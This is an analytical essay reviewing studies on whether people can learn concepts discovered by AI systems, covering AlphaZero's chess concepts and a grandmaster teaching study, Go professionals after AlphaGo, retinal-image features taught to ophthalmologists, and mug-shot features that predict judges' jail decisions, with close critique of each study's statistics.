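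| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games have 412 (about 5%) more independent directions than the human games. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, so they concentrated on layers 19 and 23. They argue that greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't explain the difference, because the input ranks are almost equal.

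That argument is weaker than it looks, because two sets of games can put the same pieces on the same squares but in different combinations. The input rank would hardly change, but the later layers would reflect the difference because the network responds to combinations. It would help to compare the rank between two groups of human games, such as games from different centuries. If it also differs by several hundred, the figure of 412 is weak evidence of superhuman knowledge. The human games may also vary in directions that AlphaZero's do not, which comparing totals cannot reveal.

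The ranks only suggested where to look. To judge individual concepts, Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions of variation from each set of activations and tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first k of them. The novelty score is

(error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions),

where each error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the best reconstruction. Take **v** = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the main direction in human games is (1, 0, 0), it can supply the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0, 1, 0), it leaves an error of 0.36, and the score is 0.28. The researchers accepted a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better for every value of k that they tried.

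The novelty test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. At these rates, 24 out of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test.

A concept passes if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may still know it. A familiar idea that AlphaZero uses more often could pass. So could an idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get to play because their opponents avoid it, since game records contain only the moves people played, not those they considered. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which favors them in this test. Deriving vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many passed would have shown how large that advantage is.

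Using AlphaZero's network to represent human knowledge causes another problem. The activations for a grandmaster's position record what the network computes when it processes that position, not what the grandmaster was thinking. If people have a concept that the network lacks, it won't appear in either set of activations. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, so it may draw finer distinctions among the kinds of position that arose in them. In terms of Kim's two circles, the method compares two samples from M and never measures H directly.

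Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test for whether a chess idea is new, because a new idea usually resembles several old ones, which makes judging its novelty partly subjective. The test is a sensible way to choose which concepts to show to experts, but only the experts can tell whether they have seen a concept before.

The researchers also filtered the prototypes before showing any positions to grandmasters. They continued the games by self-play to check AlphaZero's evaluations, and rejected positions where its predicted result changed along the suggested lines. They also removed by hand endgames for which chess databases already list the correct play. They did not require the best move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have favoured short tactical combinations over long-term plans.

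To get some idea of what the new concepts meant, Schut and colleagues linked them to known ones. They linked one concept to another if the strength of the first helped to predict the strength of the second across 2,000 positions. One discovered concept was linked to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and to recapturing pieces. A student that had studied one concept also did better on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, so the links contain some information. But there are 180,609 links among 791 concepts, or about 228 leading to each, which is too many to describe what a concept means.

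### Trials on concepts people already know

Schut and colleagues tested the optimisation on familiar concepts, because nobody knows the correct vector for a new one. They learned each concept's vector from one set of examples and checked how often it satisfied the inequalities on other examples. A random vector would satisfy them about half the time.

In layer 19, vectors for the presence of a particular piece were right 99% of the time. This was an easy test, because the researchers had made the negative examples by removing that piece from the board. Ten examples were often enough. Vectors for openings did equally well, and those for 14 themes from a collection of strategic puzzles scored 92%. For the concepts in Stockfish's evaluation formula, the average was only 76%, and results varied widely. One measure of White's king safety scored 0 in layer 19 and 1 in each of the three other layers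 tested. Material, a count of the pieces each side has left, scored between 0.6 and 0.8. McGrath and colleagues had found that Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers as AlphaZero's training went on.

These results show that many human concepts correspond to directions in AlphaZero's network, and that the optimisation can find them from few examples. They are weaker evidence about the search for new concepts, where each vector seems to come from a single position rather than 100 positions grouped by an expert. Another weakness is that the strategic test only checks whether a vector scores AlphaZero's preferred plan above a worse one, so a vector for "this is going well" would pass for all 14 themes.

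The researchers also wanted to know whether the vectors affect what AlphaZero plays. They changed the activation at one layer and let the network finish its calculation from there:

new **z** = (1 − α)**z** + αβ(‖**z**‖/‖**v**‖)**v**,

where ‖ ‖ is a vector's ordinary length, α sets how far to move away from the original activation, and β sets the size of the added concept vector. Adding the vector for a strategic theme could improve the network's success on puzzles with that theme. The vectors that had done best in the earlier test helped most, which is what one would expect if they had captured the themes.

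The added concept vector is so small that it may not explain the improvement. Schut and colleagues chose β = 0.01. With α = 0.5, the formula halves the original activation and adds a concept vector only a hundredth as long as what remains, so most of the change is shrinkage. When they tuned β on two themes, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 moved the score in layer 23 only from 59.4 to 58.6. Adding a random vector of the same length, or the vector for a different theme, would have shown whether the concept was responsible for the improvement, but they report neither comparison in the preprint.

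### A chess model without search

If the later layers of a chess network hold its least human ideas, other chess programs should show a similar pattern. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for one in an 18-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use. The model has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without search.

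They trained three kinds of detector to recognise six strategic themes from the model's activations. One adapted Schut and colleagues' concept vectors by penalising failed inequalities instead of forbidding them. As printed, a vector of zeros minimises this formula too. In the early layers, the concept vectors recognised well-defined themes with 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

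Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model's representations become "alien" in the layers that make it a strong player. The measurements support only the claim that human concepts become harder to detect in those layers. The last layers produce the move and may drop information that is no longer needed for it, so the loss of a human concept doesn't imply that a new machine concept has replaced it. The study also compares layers within only one model. It would have needed a weaker model too to show that playing better means moving away from human concepts.

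Their other test used Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each theme. Concept vectors learned from ordinary chess detected knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) with 83.6% accuracy in ordinary positions and 72.4% in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues attribute such drops to memorised patterns. That is plausible, because the model also plays Chess960 far worse. But the two sets of positions came from different sources and experts, which could account for part of the drop.

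The 92% that Schut and colleagues obtained for strategic themes in AlphaZero's layer 19 doesn't contradict these results, because the tasks were different. Their vectors had to score AlphaZero's plan higher than a worse one, while Lomasov and colleagues' vectors had to separate positions that contain a theme from positions that don't.

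## Did the grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts?

The filters relied on AlphaZero's own network, so they could not show whether strong players already knew a concept or could learn it. To find out, Schut and colleagues gave chess puzzles to four grandmasters who had all won a world title and were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. They don't say which player got which score, but the chess blogger jk_182 names the four in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (2024) as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik and Gukesh have held the main world championship, Hou the women's title and Vachier-Lagrave the title in blitz, a very fast form of chess.

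Three of the players worked on three concepts each and the other worked on four. No two players had the same concept, so there were 13 concepts in all. The study had three phases:

1. The player looked at four positions for each concept and chose a move in each.
2. The player saw the same positions again, this time with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated.
3. The player chose moves in four new positions for each concept.

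An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers randomly assigned positions to Phase 1 or Phase 3 and asked the players to summarise their thinking at every stage.

Chess coaches often teach similarly, with sets of puzzles on a theme such as sacrifices. A coach can also say what the theme is, but the grandmasters never saw a label for any concept. Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the Phase 1 puzzles twice. Three of the players saw 24 different positions and the other saw 32, so each player had only four examples of each concept to learn from.

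| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |
| Total | 13/52 | 24/51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The first player, who had solved no puzzles in Phase 1, accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. After studying AlphaZero's answers, the players still missed about half of the new puzzles. The 15 in the table is probably a misprint for 16, since the paper reports the fourth player's gain as 6%, which fits 7 out of 16 but not 7 out of 15.

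### How much could be luck?

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With only four puzzles before training and four after, a score can easily change by chance. If the training did nothing and players had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle, which is the overall success rate across both phases, we would expect scores to rise on four or five concepts and fall on as many. The actual result was better than that, but if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 11% of the time.

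This count ignores the size of the changes. Schut and colleagues do use it, and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary if researchers repeated the study with other concepts of the same kind. The usual formula is

SE = √[Σ(g − ḡ)² / (n − 1)] / √n,

where g is the gain on one concept, ḡ is the average gain and n is the number of concepts.

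The average is right, since 11 extra puzzles divided by 13 concepts is 0.85, but this formula cannot give a standard error as small as 0.12. Players solve whole puzzles, so every gain is a whole number. Eight gains are positive, three are zero and two are negative, and they add up to 11. They vary least if there are five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three of zero and two losses of one. The squared differences from the average then add up to 15.7. Dividing by 12 and taking the square root gives 1.14, and dividing that by √13 gives a standard error of 0.32, the smallest that fits the published counts.

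The main text of the article gives 0.12 without a formula. Before the final square root, the smallest possible standard error comes to 0.10, which is close to 0.12, so Schut and colleagues may have forgotten to take the root, but this is a guess. Outsiders can't check, because the team withholds the players' individual answers for privacy.

The correction makes the result much less certain. With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven standard errors above zero, too far for luck to be a plausible explanation. With 0.32, it is 2.7 standard errors above zero. In the most favourable case, a standard t-test gives about a 2% chance of an average this far from zero if the training had no effect. If the gains were more uneven, that chance could rise above 5%, the usual limit for calling a result significant. Even in the most favourable case, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere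 from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept.

The calculation also treats the 13 concepts as independent, although each player was tested on three or four of them. A player who was more alert in Phase 3, or who had worked out what sort of answer the researchers wanted, would tend to improve on all of their concepts. Averaging each player's results avoids this problem but leaves only four numbers, and the same kind of test then gives a probability of about 6%.

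The players probably did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but by how much is very uncertain. The result for each concept comes from one person and eight puzzles, which is too little data to show which concepts people can learn. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one. In their abstract, they describe the human study as "preliminary". The journal's summary makes the stronger claim that the work shows machine-guided teaching to be possible at the highest human level.

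### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

Schut and colleagues explain two of the puzzles in detail. Both belong to the same concept, and the grandmaster who studied it missed both in Phase 1.

Chess notation identifies a square by a letter, from a to h starting at White's left, and a number, from 1 to 8 starting at White's side. In the first puzzle, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, near the centre, a move that fits general principles. AlphaZero moved the same bishop further, to g5. Black can attack it there by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. In AlphaZero's main line, the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

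White has used two moves to put the bishop on e3, and Black has used one to push the pawn to h6. The position is what the grandmaster's move would have produced, except that Black has had a free pawn move. A free move normally helps the player who gets it, but this one harms Black because the pawn there leaves the king less secure.

The harm shows up four moves later. Black castles, which moves the king to that side of the board. The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. Almost any player would move the queen to safety, but AlphaZero takes the knight with a pawn, lets Black capture the queen, and recaptures with its own bishop. By the values that beginners learn, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White continues to develop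 pieces against an exposed king and stands better, though it has no immediate checkmate. The same sacrifice would lose if the black pawn were still on h7.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is a familiar idea. They suggest the novelty is that AlphaZero uses it to prepare a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage. jk_182 also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop move. If White plays the natural move, Black can exchange knights, move another knight aside and advance a pawn to f5, with a good position. A pawn on h6 makes that advance less effective.

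In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. Its purpose becomes clear five moves later, when White pushes the b-pawn in front of its own king and lets Black's queen capture it with check. White's king steps into the corner, and White is better after several more moves and another sacrifice. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster clearly explained what the queen move does in that position, writing that it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and helps with the later pawn advance, which was "not natural".

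The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying four examples of this concept, and two of four new puzzles afterwards. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that people can learn the concept. It might be, but chance could also explain the improvement. A player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would improve by at least two puzzles about one time in ten, and the study tried 13 concepts.

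### Did they lack the concept or the calculation?

The grandmaster could have failed to play the bishop move without lacking any concept. jk_182 argues that people often know an idea and notice it but don't play it, because they overlook a critical move later in the line. Weighing ideas against each other is also often harder than finding them. The grandmaster may well have considered attacking from g5 and rejected it, because its value depends partly on an improbable queen sacrifice four moves later. In that case AlphaZero's advantage is calculation, and it has no concept to pass on.

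This explains the low scores in Phase 1 well, but it explains their later rise less well. Looking through 12 or 16 solutions can hardly have made world champions better at calculating, so if the improvement is real, they must have learned something else, possibly what to calculate. A player who has just seen several queen sacrifices for long-term advantage may spend two more minutes on the next one before dismissing it.

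Schut and colleagues give a similar explanation of how AlphaZero differs from people. They think people have expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and AlphaZero developed different ones. It gives less weight to the material value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. It also selects moves only for their strength, while people choose moves to trouble a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time. If this is right, the grandmasters already knew the components of these concepts and needed to learn when to combine them. Whether such a combination counts as a new concept depends on how one defines "new", but it is less exotic than the idea that move 37 is supposed to represent.

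The format of the lessons may have made this harder to learn. The reason for moving the bishop to g5 becomes clear only when a player compares the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h6 to the same sacrifice with the pawn on h7. A player who sees only AlphaZero's preferred lines has to make that comparison alone. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero in each position, so they can see why it didn't choose those moves. They also gave the players a fixed amount of time and think more might have helped.

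### Learning the concept or learning the test

The most serious rival explanation is that Phase 2 taught the players to look for strange moves. They had missed 39 of the 52 puzzles in Phase 1, and then saw AlphaZero's answers, many of which went against the usual principles of chess. Anyone would then trust the natural move less in the next set of puzzles, and that alone could raise the scores, even if the player had learned nothing about a specific concept. The first player's jump from zero to five is what one would expect if the player had assumed the first positions were ordinary and then realised they were not.

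Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They reply that top players routinely search for hidden ideas and so are probably harder to prime than weaker players. But even a player who is used to searching for unusual moves doesn't normally know that most of the positions in front of them contain one. In a normal game the natural move is usually good, and a strong player is right to favour it. The grandmasters learned from Phase 2 that these positions were different, which is as useful for a world champion to know as for anyone else.

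A control group could have answered this question. When Schut and colleagues taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they used students that studied random positions as a control, but they had no control for the grandmasters. They could not have learned much from comparing two groups of two grandmasters, but each player could have served as his or her own control. For example, the first player could also have solved some of the second player's puzzles in Phase 3. If the training had only made players more suspicious of natural moves, the first player would have improved on both sets. If it had taught particular concepts, the first player would have improved more on the concepts he or she had studied.

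The researchers had practical reasons for not doing this. Each puzzle took a long time, the players had little to spare, and nobody could tell beforehand which concepts people could learn. They chose to test more concepts less thoroughly, which is sensible for a first attempt.

Differences in difficulty are a smaller problem. Schut and colleagues note that some puzzles may be harder than others, but they assigned the positions at random, so neither phase should have had harder puzzles on average. An uneven split could still have affected particular concepts, which may be why scores fell on two of them. The researchers also mention overthinking, which could have the same effect. Such accidents make the results noisier without pushing them in one direction, and the corrected standard error already allows for them, but not for priming, which would raise nearly every score.

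As with the networks, only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, so a grandmaster who chose a different move of equal strength would have got no credit. The players could therefore have raised their scores by learning which of several equally good moves AlphaZero tends to choose, without playing any better. A strong chess program could test for this by evaluating every move the players chose, to see whether their moves in Phase 3 were closer in strength to the best available than their moves in Phase 1. This would also show whether players who missed AlphaZero's move had come closer to it in strength. Only the team can run this check while the individual answers remain private.

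At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero well. Doggers reports in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that Kramnik contributed to McGrath and colleagues' earlier work on human concepts in its network. A popular book, *Game Changer*, had also analysed AlphaZero's games, so the other participants may have seen some of the ideas common in its play. Earlier exposure would not by itself explain an improvement between two phases of the study, but it might have left a player with less to learn or made AlphaZero's moves easier to guess after a few reminders.

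The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They are among the best living judges of chess, so their surprise is better evidence that the ideas were new than the numerical filter was. But people can admire a solution without being able to find the next one, just as Go professionals could explain move 37 without knowing when to play a similar move. Only the Phase 3 scores are evidence of whether the grandmasters could find such solutions themselves.

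As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication with human players, although one would be feasible. DeepMind does not share AlphaZero or its games, but Schut and colleagues published all the positions they used with the grandmasters. Researchers could give these positions to other strong players, with a control condition, and could extract new concepts from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. The players would not have to be world champions, but Schut and colleagues suspect that less expert players would need a different kind of teaching.

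### What was the concept called?

None of the concepts had a name. Schut and colleagues expect that people may need new language to learn machine-only concepts in other fields, but chess didn't require it because grandmasters are so good at finding patterns in examples. The grandmasters worked from moves alone, which also avoided the risk of teaching them from a wrong explanation.

The researchers did describe the concept behind the bishop and queen moves to readers of the paper. It roughly involves improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's, while using tactical weaknesses for long-term ends. They warn that this description may not fully capture the concept, and say it is perhaps unclear exactly what the two examples have in common.

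Chess players who read about the study had the same trouble. In the forum discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader could find no common theme in the two positions. Another quoted the researchers' description and said it seemed "a bit too broad to give a simple name to". The criticism is fair because the description would fit a great many good moves by grandmasters, so someone who knew only the description could not pick out the positions that belong to the concept.

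The first reader then asked whether something nobody can articulate is a concept or just a random mixture of information in AlphaZero's network. Someone else answered that strong players often act on ideas they can't put into words. That is true, and cyclists do the same when they countersteer, but it shows only that an indescribable concept is possible. Showing that this one is real would require a person to study some examples and then do better on new examples of the same concept than on puzzles of a different kind. The networks passed roughly that test, but the grandmaster who went from none to two did not take it.

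Schut and colleagues also argue more generally that words come with existing ideas attached, so any description of a new concept will make it look like an old one, and "a truly novel concept may require a new corresponding term". The premise seems right as a warning about how people will read a description, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, since familiar English words are enough to explain *jeong*. The problem with the published description is that it is vague, and naming the concept would not make it more precise.

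Even a meaningless name might have helped the players, though, because they had no explicit indication of which puzzles belonged together. If the concepts were mixed within a set, a player had to sort 12 positions into three groups before working out what the positions in each group had in common. Labelling the puzzles "concept 1", "concept 2" and "concept 3" would have shown players the groups without suggesting anything about the content. Researchers could test this by giving labels to half the players in a larger study and comparing their Phase 3 scores with those of the other half.

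## What have people learned from machines outside the grandmaster study?

The grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero, but the study was small and nobody could say exactly what the concepts were. Other cases have more data, a clearer concept or a better test. For each, we can ask whether the concept was new to people, whether they learned to use it, and whether anyone named it.

### Professional Go since 2016

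Go has the longest record. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position they had KataGo choose its own move, then compared the estimated chances of winning after that move and after the human one. The human move's score is

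100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move),

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the professional's 49%, the professional scores 97.

Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The typical move improved by about 0.6 percentage points. Over the 30 moves a player makes in the first 60, this adds up to roughly 18 percentage points in the chance of winning against an opponent who has not improved. Shin and colleagues had no control group, but it is hard to think of another cause for such an abrupt change after such a long plateau.

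They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. These new moves began to come earlier in the game and got better. Before 2016 they scored about 0.61 points below other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 below.

Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty may have caused part of the overall improvement, but their figures give this little direct support. Each game has only one new move among the first 60, so these moves account for about 3% of the total improvement, even though they improved more than other moves. An early new move might lead to better play later on, but the regression doesn't test that. Players may also have started checking new ideas with a program at home and discarding the bad ones.

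Did the professionals understand the programs' play better, or did they just memorise moves? Shin and colleagues tried several ways of telling these apart:

- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved after 2016.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.
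- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record hardly changed the rise in novelty.

The last test is weak because 600,000 moves, at 60 moves a game, contain only 10,000 openings, a tiny sample of what professionals could have explored with a program. The evidence from moves 21 to 50 is better, though it doesn't rule out memorising on a smaller scale. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners, and a corner can look familiar even when the whole board is new. For example, professionals now often invade a corner at its 3-3 point in the first few moves, which their teachers would have called premature. A player can memorise the follow-up moves and use them in thousands of different games.

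Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, reached similar results with 749,190 moves. Professionals improved most early in the game, young players gained more than older ones, and the players' moves agreed more often with the program's. Copying and understanding would both increase agreement, so the increase doesn't show whether players understood the moves. A better test would slightly alter positions so that the program's usual move becomes a mistake, because players who had only memorised the move would still play it.

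So professionals clearly learned to play better, and probably not only by rote, but neither study identifies a concept they learned. The 3-3 invasion already had a name, and professionals changed their view of when it was good.

### AlphaZero and the rook's pawn

In chess, Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan tried to put AlphaZero's ideas into words. They studied its games by hand and sorted what they found into themes for their book *Game Changer* (2019), including outposts, piece activity, "colour complexes" (control of squares of one colour) and "the march of the rook's pawn". Most of this is standard chess vocabulary. The last phrase is more distinctive, but any chess player can guess that it means advancing the pawn at the edge of the board towards the opposing king.

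This pawn also features in the best-known attempt to measure whether top players adopted AlphaZero's ideas. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treated AlphaZero's arrival as a natural experiment. They concluded that Magnus Carlsen, the player with the highest classical rating in history, had learned and adopted new ideas from it, and that other players "may have also done the same". Carlsen called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player, according to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*.

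The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract, was enthusiastic about the paper but doubted that the effect was large. He credits AlphaZero with only a few new ideas. Pushing the h-pawn is often better than people thought, and a white pawn on h6 can be a stronger attacking weapon than they thought. Putting the queen in the corner on a1 is occasionally good, and some openings from the early 20th century are better than their later reputation. Cowen thinks these ideas account for a very small part of the recent improvement in chess, far less than the internet, which has helped find more good players. He also doubts that they explain much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019, because Carlsen has lost games since then.

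Cowen's doubts seem reasonable. A world champion changes many things at once, so one player's change of style is weak evidence about its cause. The list also shows how hard it is to say whether an idea is new. Cowen notes that many weak players already liked pushing the h-pawn, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. AlphaZero contributed a better judgment of when the push works, which is harder to name, copy or count in game records than a rule like "push the h-pawn more often."

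*When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) uses 271 hours of transcribed commentary to trace how professional chess changed as deep-learning programs arrived. Searching similar transcripts for terms that became common only after AlphaZero might show whether players have coined words for subtler ideas.

### Telling a man's retina from a woman's

Medicine offers a cleaner example of something experts did not know. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, obtained a similar result with software that builds the network automatically. In a separate set of patients, their model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes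 but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision. They took this as a sign that the fovea is important to the model, but it is only a hint, since such disease may also change other parts of the photograph.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tested whether people can learn what a network has detected in retinal photographs. The task was to identify a patient's sex, which is a good test because the right answer is on record for every patient, though there is no practical need to get it from a photograph.

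They trained a network to classify the photographs and used visualisations of its behaviour to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine of these held up on new photographs, and five of the nine held up again on a third set. If all 14 had been false, and each had a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, on average fewer than one would have passed the first check and almost none would have passed both. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

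The team then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance, or than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterwards, their performance was 2.63 standard deviations higher. This is a very large effect by the usual conventions, but doctors could improve this much and still make many mistakes. On a test of 100 photographs, people who guess will score about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so a rise of 2.63 standard deviations would take them to about 63. It would also be useful to know how much doctors would improve by practising on photographs with the answers, without being taught the features.

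This case answers the first two questions better than either game does. The doctors learned to do a task they could not do before. Delavari and colleagues did not need a new word, because "longer blood vessels" is a good description. Four of their five features concern the amount and branching of the vessels, so these four may be aspects of a single difference, but nobody seems to have named it.

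The same laboratory has since studied a question with more medical use. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention* (2026) describes a network that classifies the sex of patients with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. According to Centre for Brain Health's account of the study, the researchers used 2,967 photographs and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so that the network could not use those differences as shortcuts. But it could still use sex differences found in healthy eyes, so successful classification would not by itself show that the disease looks different in women.

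### What judges respond to in a face

The most complete example comes from economics. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied why American judges jail some defendants before trial and release others, a decision that by law should depend on the risk the defendant poses. They trained a neural network to predict from defendants' mug shots what judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would decide, rather than whether the defendants were dangerous.

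Judges jailed about 23% of defendants. The rate differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of mug shots with the highest predictions and the quarter with the lowest. It differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

The network might have rediscovered something people already knew, such as the influence of race. Ludwig and Mullainathan first compared the network with age, sex, race, skin colour and four traits that psychologists had studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks. They then paid people to look at pairs of mug shots and guess which defendant the judge had jailed. The guesses should reflect anything people can recognise in a face, including things they can't put into words. After ten practice pairs with feedback, the participants were right 51.4% of the time.

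The network alone explained 3.3% of the variation in judges' decisions. The known features together explained 1.6%, the human guesses alone explained 0.25%, and everything combined, including the network, explained 3.8%. These figures are small because the decisions are hard to predict, but most of what the network detected was evidently not among the known features or the human guesses. This is a better test of novelty than the one Schut and colleagues used for AlphaZero's concepts, because it measures what people know by asking them.

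### Getting from a prediction to a name

A common way to explain an image classifier is to highlight the pixels that affect its output most. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that estimates age, and the map highlighted nearly the whole face. Even a more selective map would show where to look but not what to look for, so they decided to alter the faces instead.

To do this they trained two networks against each other. One generates artificial mug shots from lists of numbers, while the other tries to tell them from real ones, until the artificial faces look realistic. The researchers start with one artificial face and repeatedly change its list of numbers, **w**, in the direction that most increases the predicted chance of jail. In outline, each step is

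new **w** = **w** + η∇m(G(**w**)),

where G(**w**) is the face that the generator produces from **w**, m is the predicted chance of jail for that face, ∇ gives the direction in which m rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Changing the pixels directly would soon produce something that no longer looked like a face. Changing **w** keeps the result realistic. After hundreds of steps the researchers have two versions of one face that differ mainly in whatever affects the prediction. In one pair, the predicted chance was 13% for one version and 41% for the other.

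They tested the method on age, where they knew what people should see. People picked the older version 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

For the jail predictions, 54 people looked at 50 pairs each and guessed which version had the higher risk. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs with feedback. We shouldn't compare this directly with the 51.4% for real mug shots, because the right answer there was an actual judge's decision, which nobody can predict well, rather than the network's own output. But the improvement over successive pairs shows that people were learning. Contrasting pairs also give learners the kind of comparison that the grandmasters had to construct themselves.

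Ludwig and Mullainathan asked the participants to describe the difference, because they worried that they would read their own ideas into the pictures if they described it themselves. Three research assistants who didn't know the findings sorted the answers into categories, and a description counted only if two of them agreed. Nearly 40% of participants had described the same thing, with words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". The researchers called it "well-groomed".

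To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new predictor on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed and had similar skin tone, then altered faces again. This time about 22% of the comments mentioned a wider, rounder or puffier face. They called this feature "heavy-faced", and sometimes "full-faced". Judges were less likely to jail people with heavier faces.

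### Checking that the name fits

Many people could agree on a description that is wrong about the network, so Ludwig and Mullainathan gave the names to new people, who had not seen the altered faces, and had them rate real mug shots on a nine-point scale. For "well-groomed", 343 people rated 32,881 photographs. The ratings matched the network's predictions, which would not have happened if the name had nothing to do with what the network had detected.

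The ratings matched the network's predictions, but loosely. Those for "well-groomed" explained 2.5% of the variation in the predictions, and those for "heavy-faced" 3.8%. Adding every previously known feature raised the total to 27%. Some of the remaining variation may be error, and some may come from features that people could name in further rounds. Some may also come from things that people can't see or have no words for, which this method would miss because it depends on what participants can describe.

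People also disagreed about how to apply the name. Two people's ratings of how well-groomed the same person looked had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Averaging many ratings solves the statistical problem. The photographs used for testing had about 11 ratings each, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

11 × 0.14 / (1 + 10 × 0.14) ≈ 0.64,

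which is good enough for research. But two individuals who both know the word "well-groomed" will often disagree about whether it fits. Sharing a name does not mean sharing a concept precisely.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then checked whether the features predict judges' decisions, not only the network's predictions. Each extra point on the "heavy-faced" scale was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of jail, and this hardly changed after they controlled for the other features. For "well-groomed", the chance was 2.0 percentage points lower, but only 1.0 lower with the controls, with a standard error of 0.5. That is at the edge of statistical significance, so the evidence for "heavy-faced" is stronger, although fewer participants noticed that feature.

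To test whether a defendant's appearance affects the decision to jail, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people to act as judges. They randomly varied the criminal record attached to each artificial face and how groomed or heavy the face looked. People were more likely to jail defendants whose faces looked less groomed and less heavy, even when the records were equivalent. This is evidence that appearance influences ordinary people's decisions, though judges in a courtroom might behave differently. The researchers say only a field experiment could settle the question.

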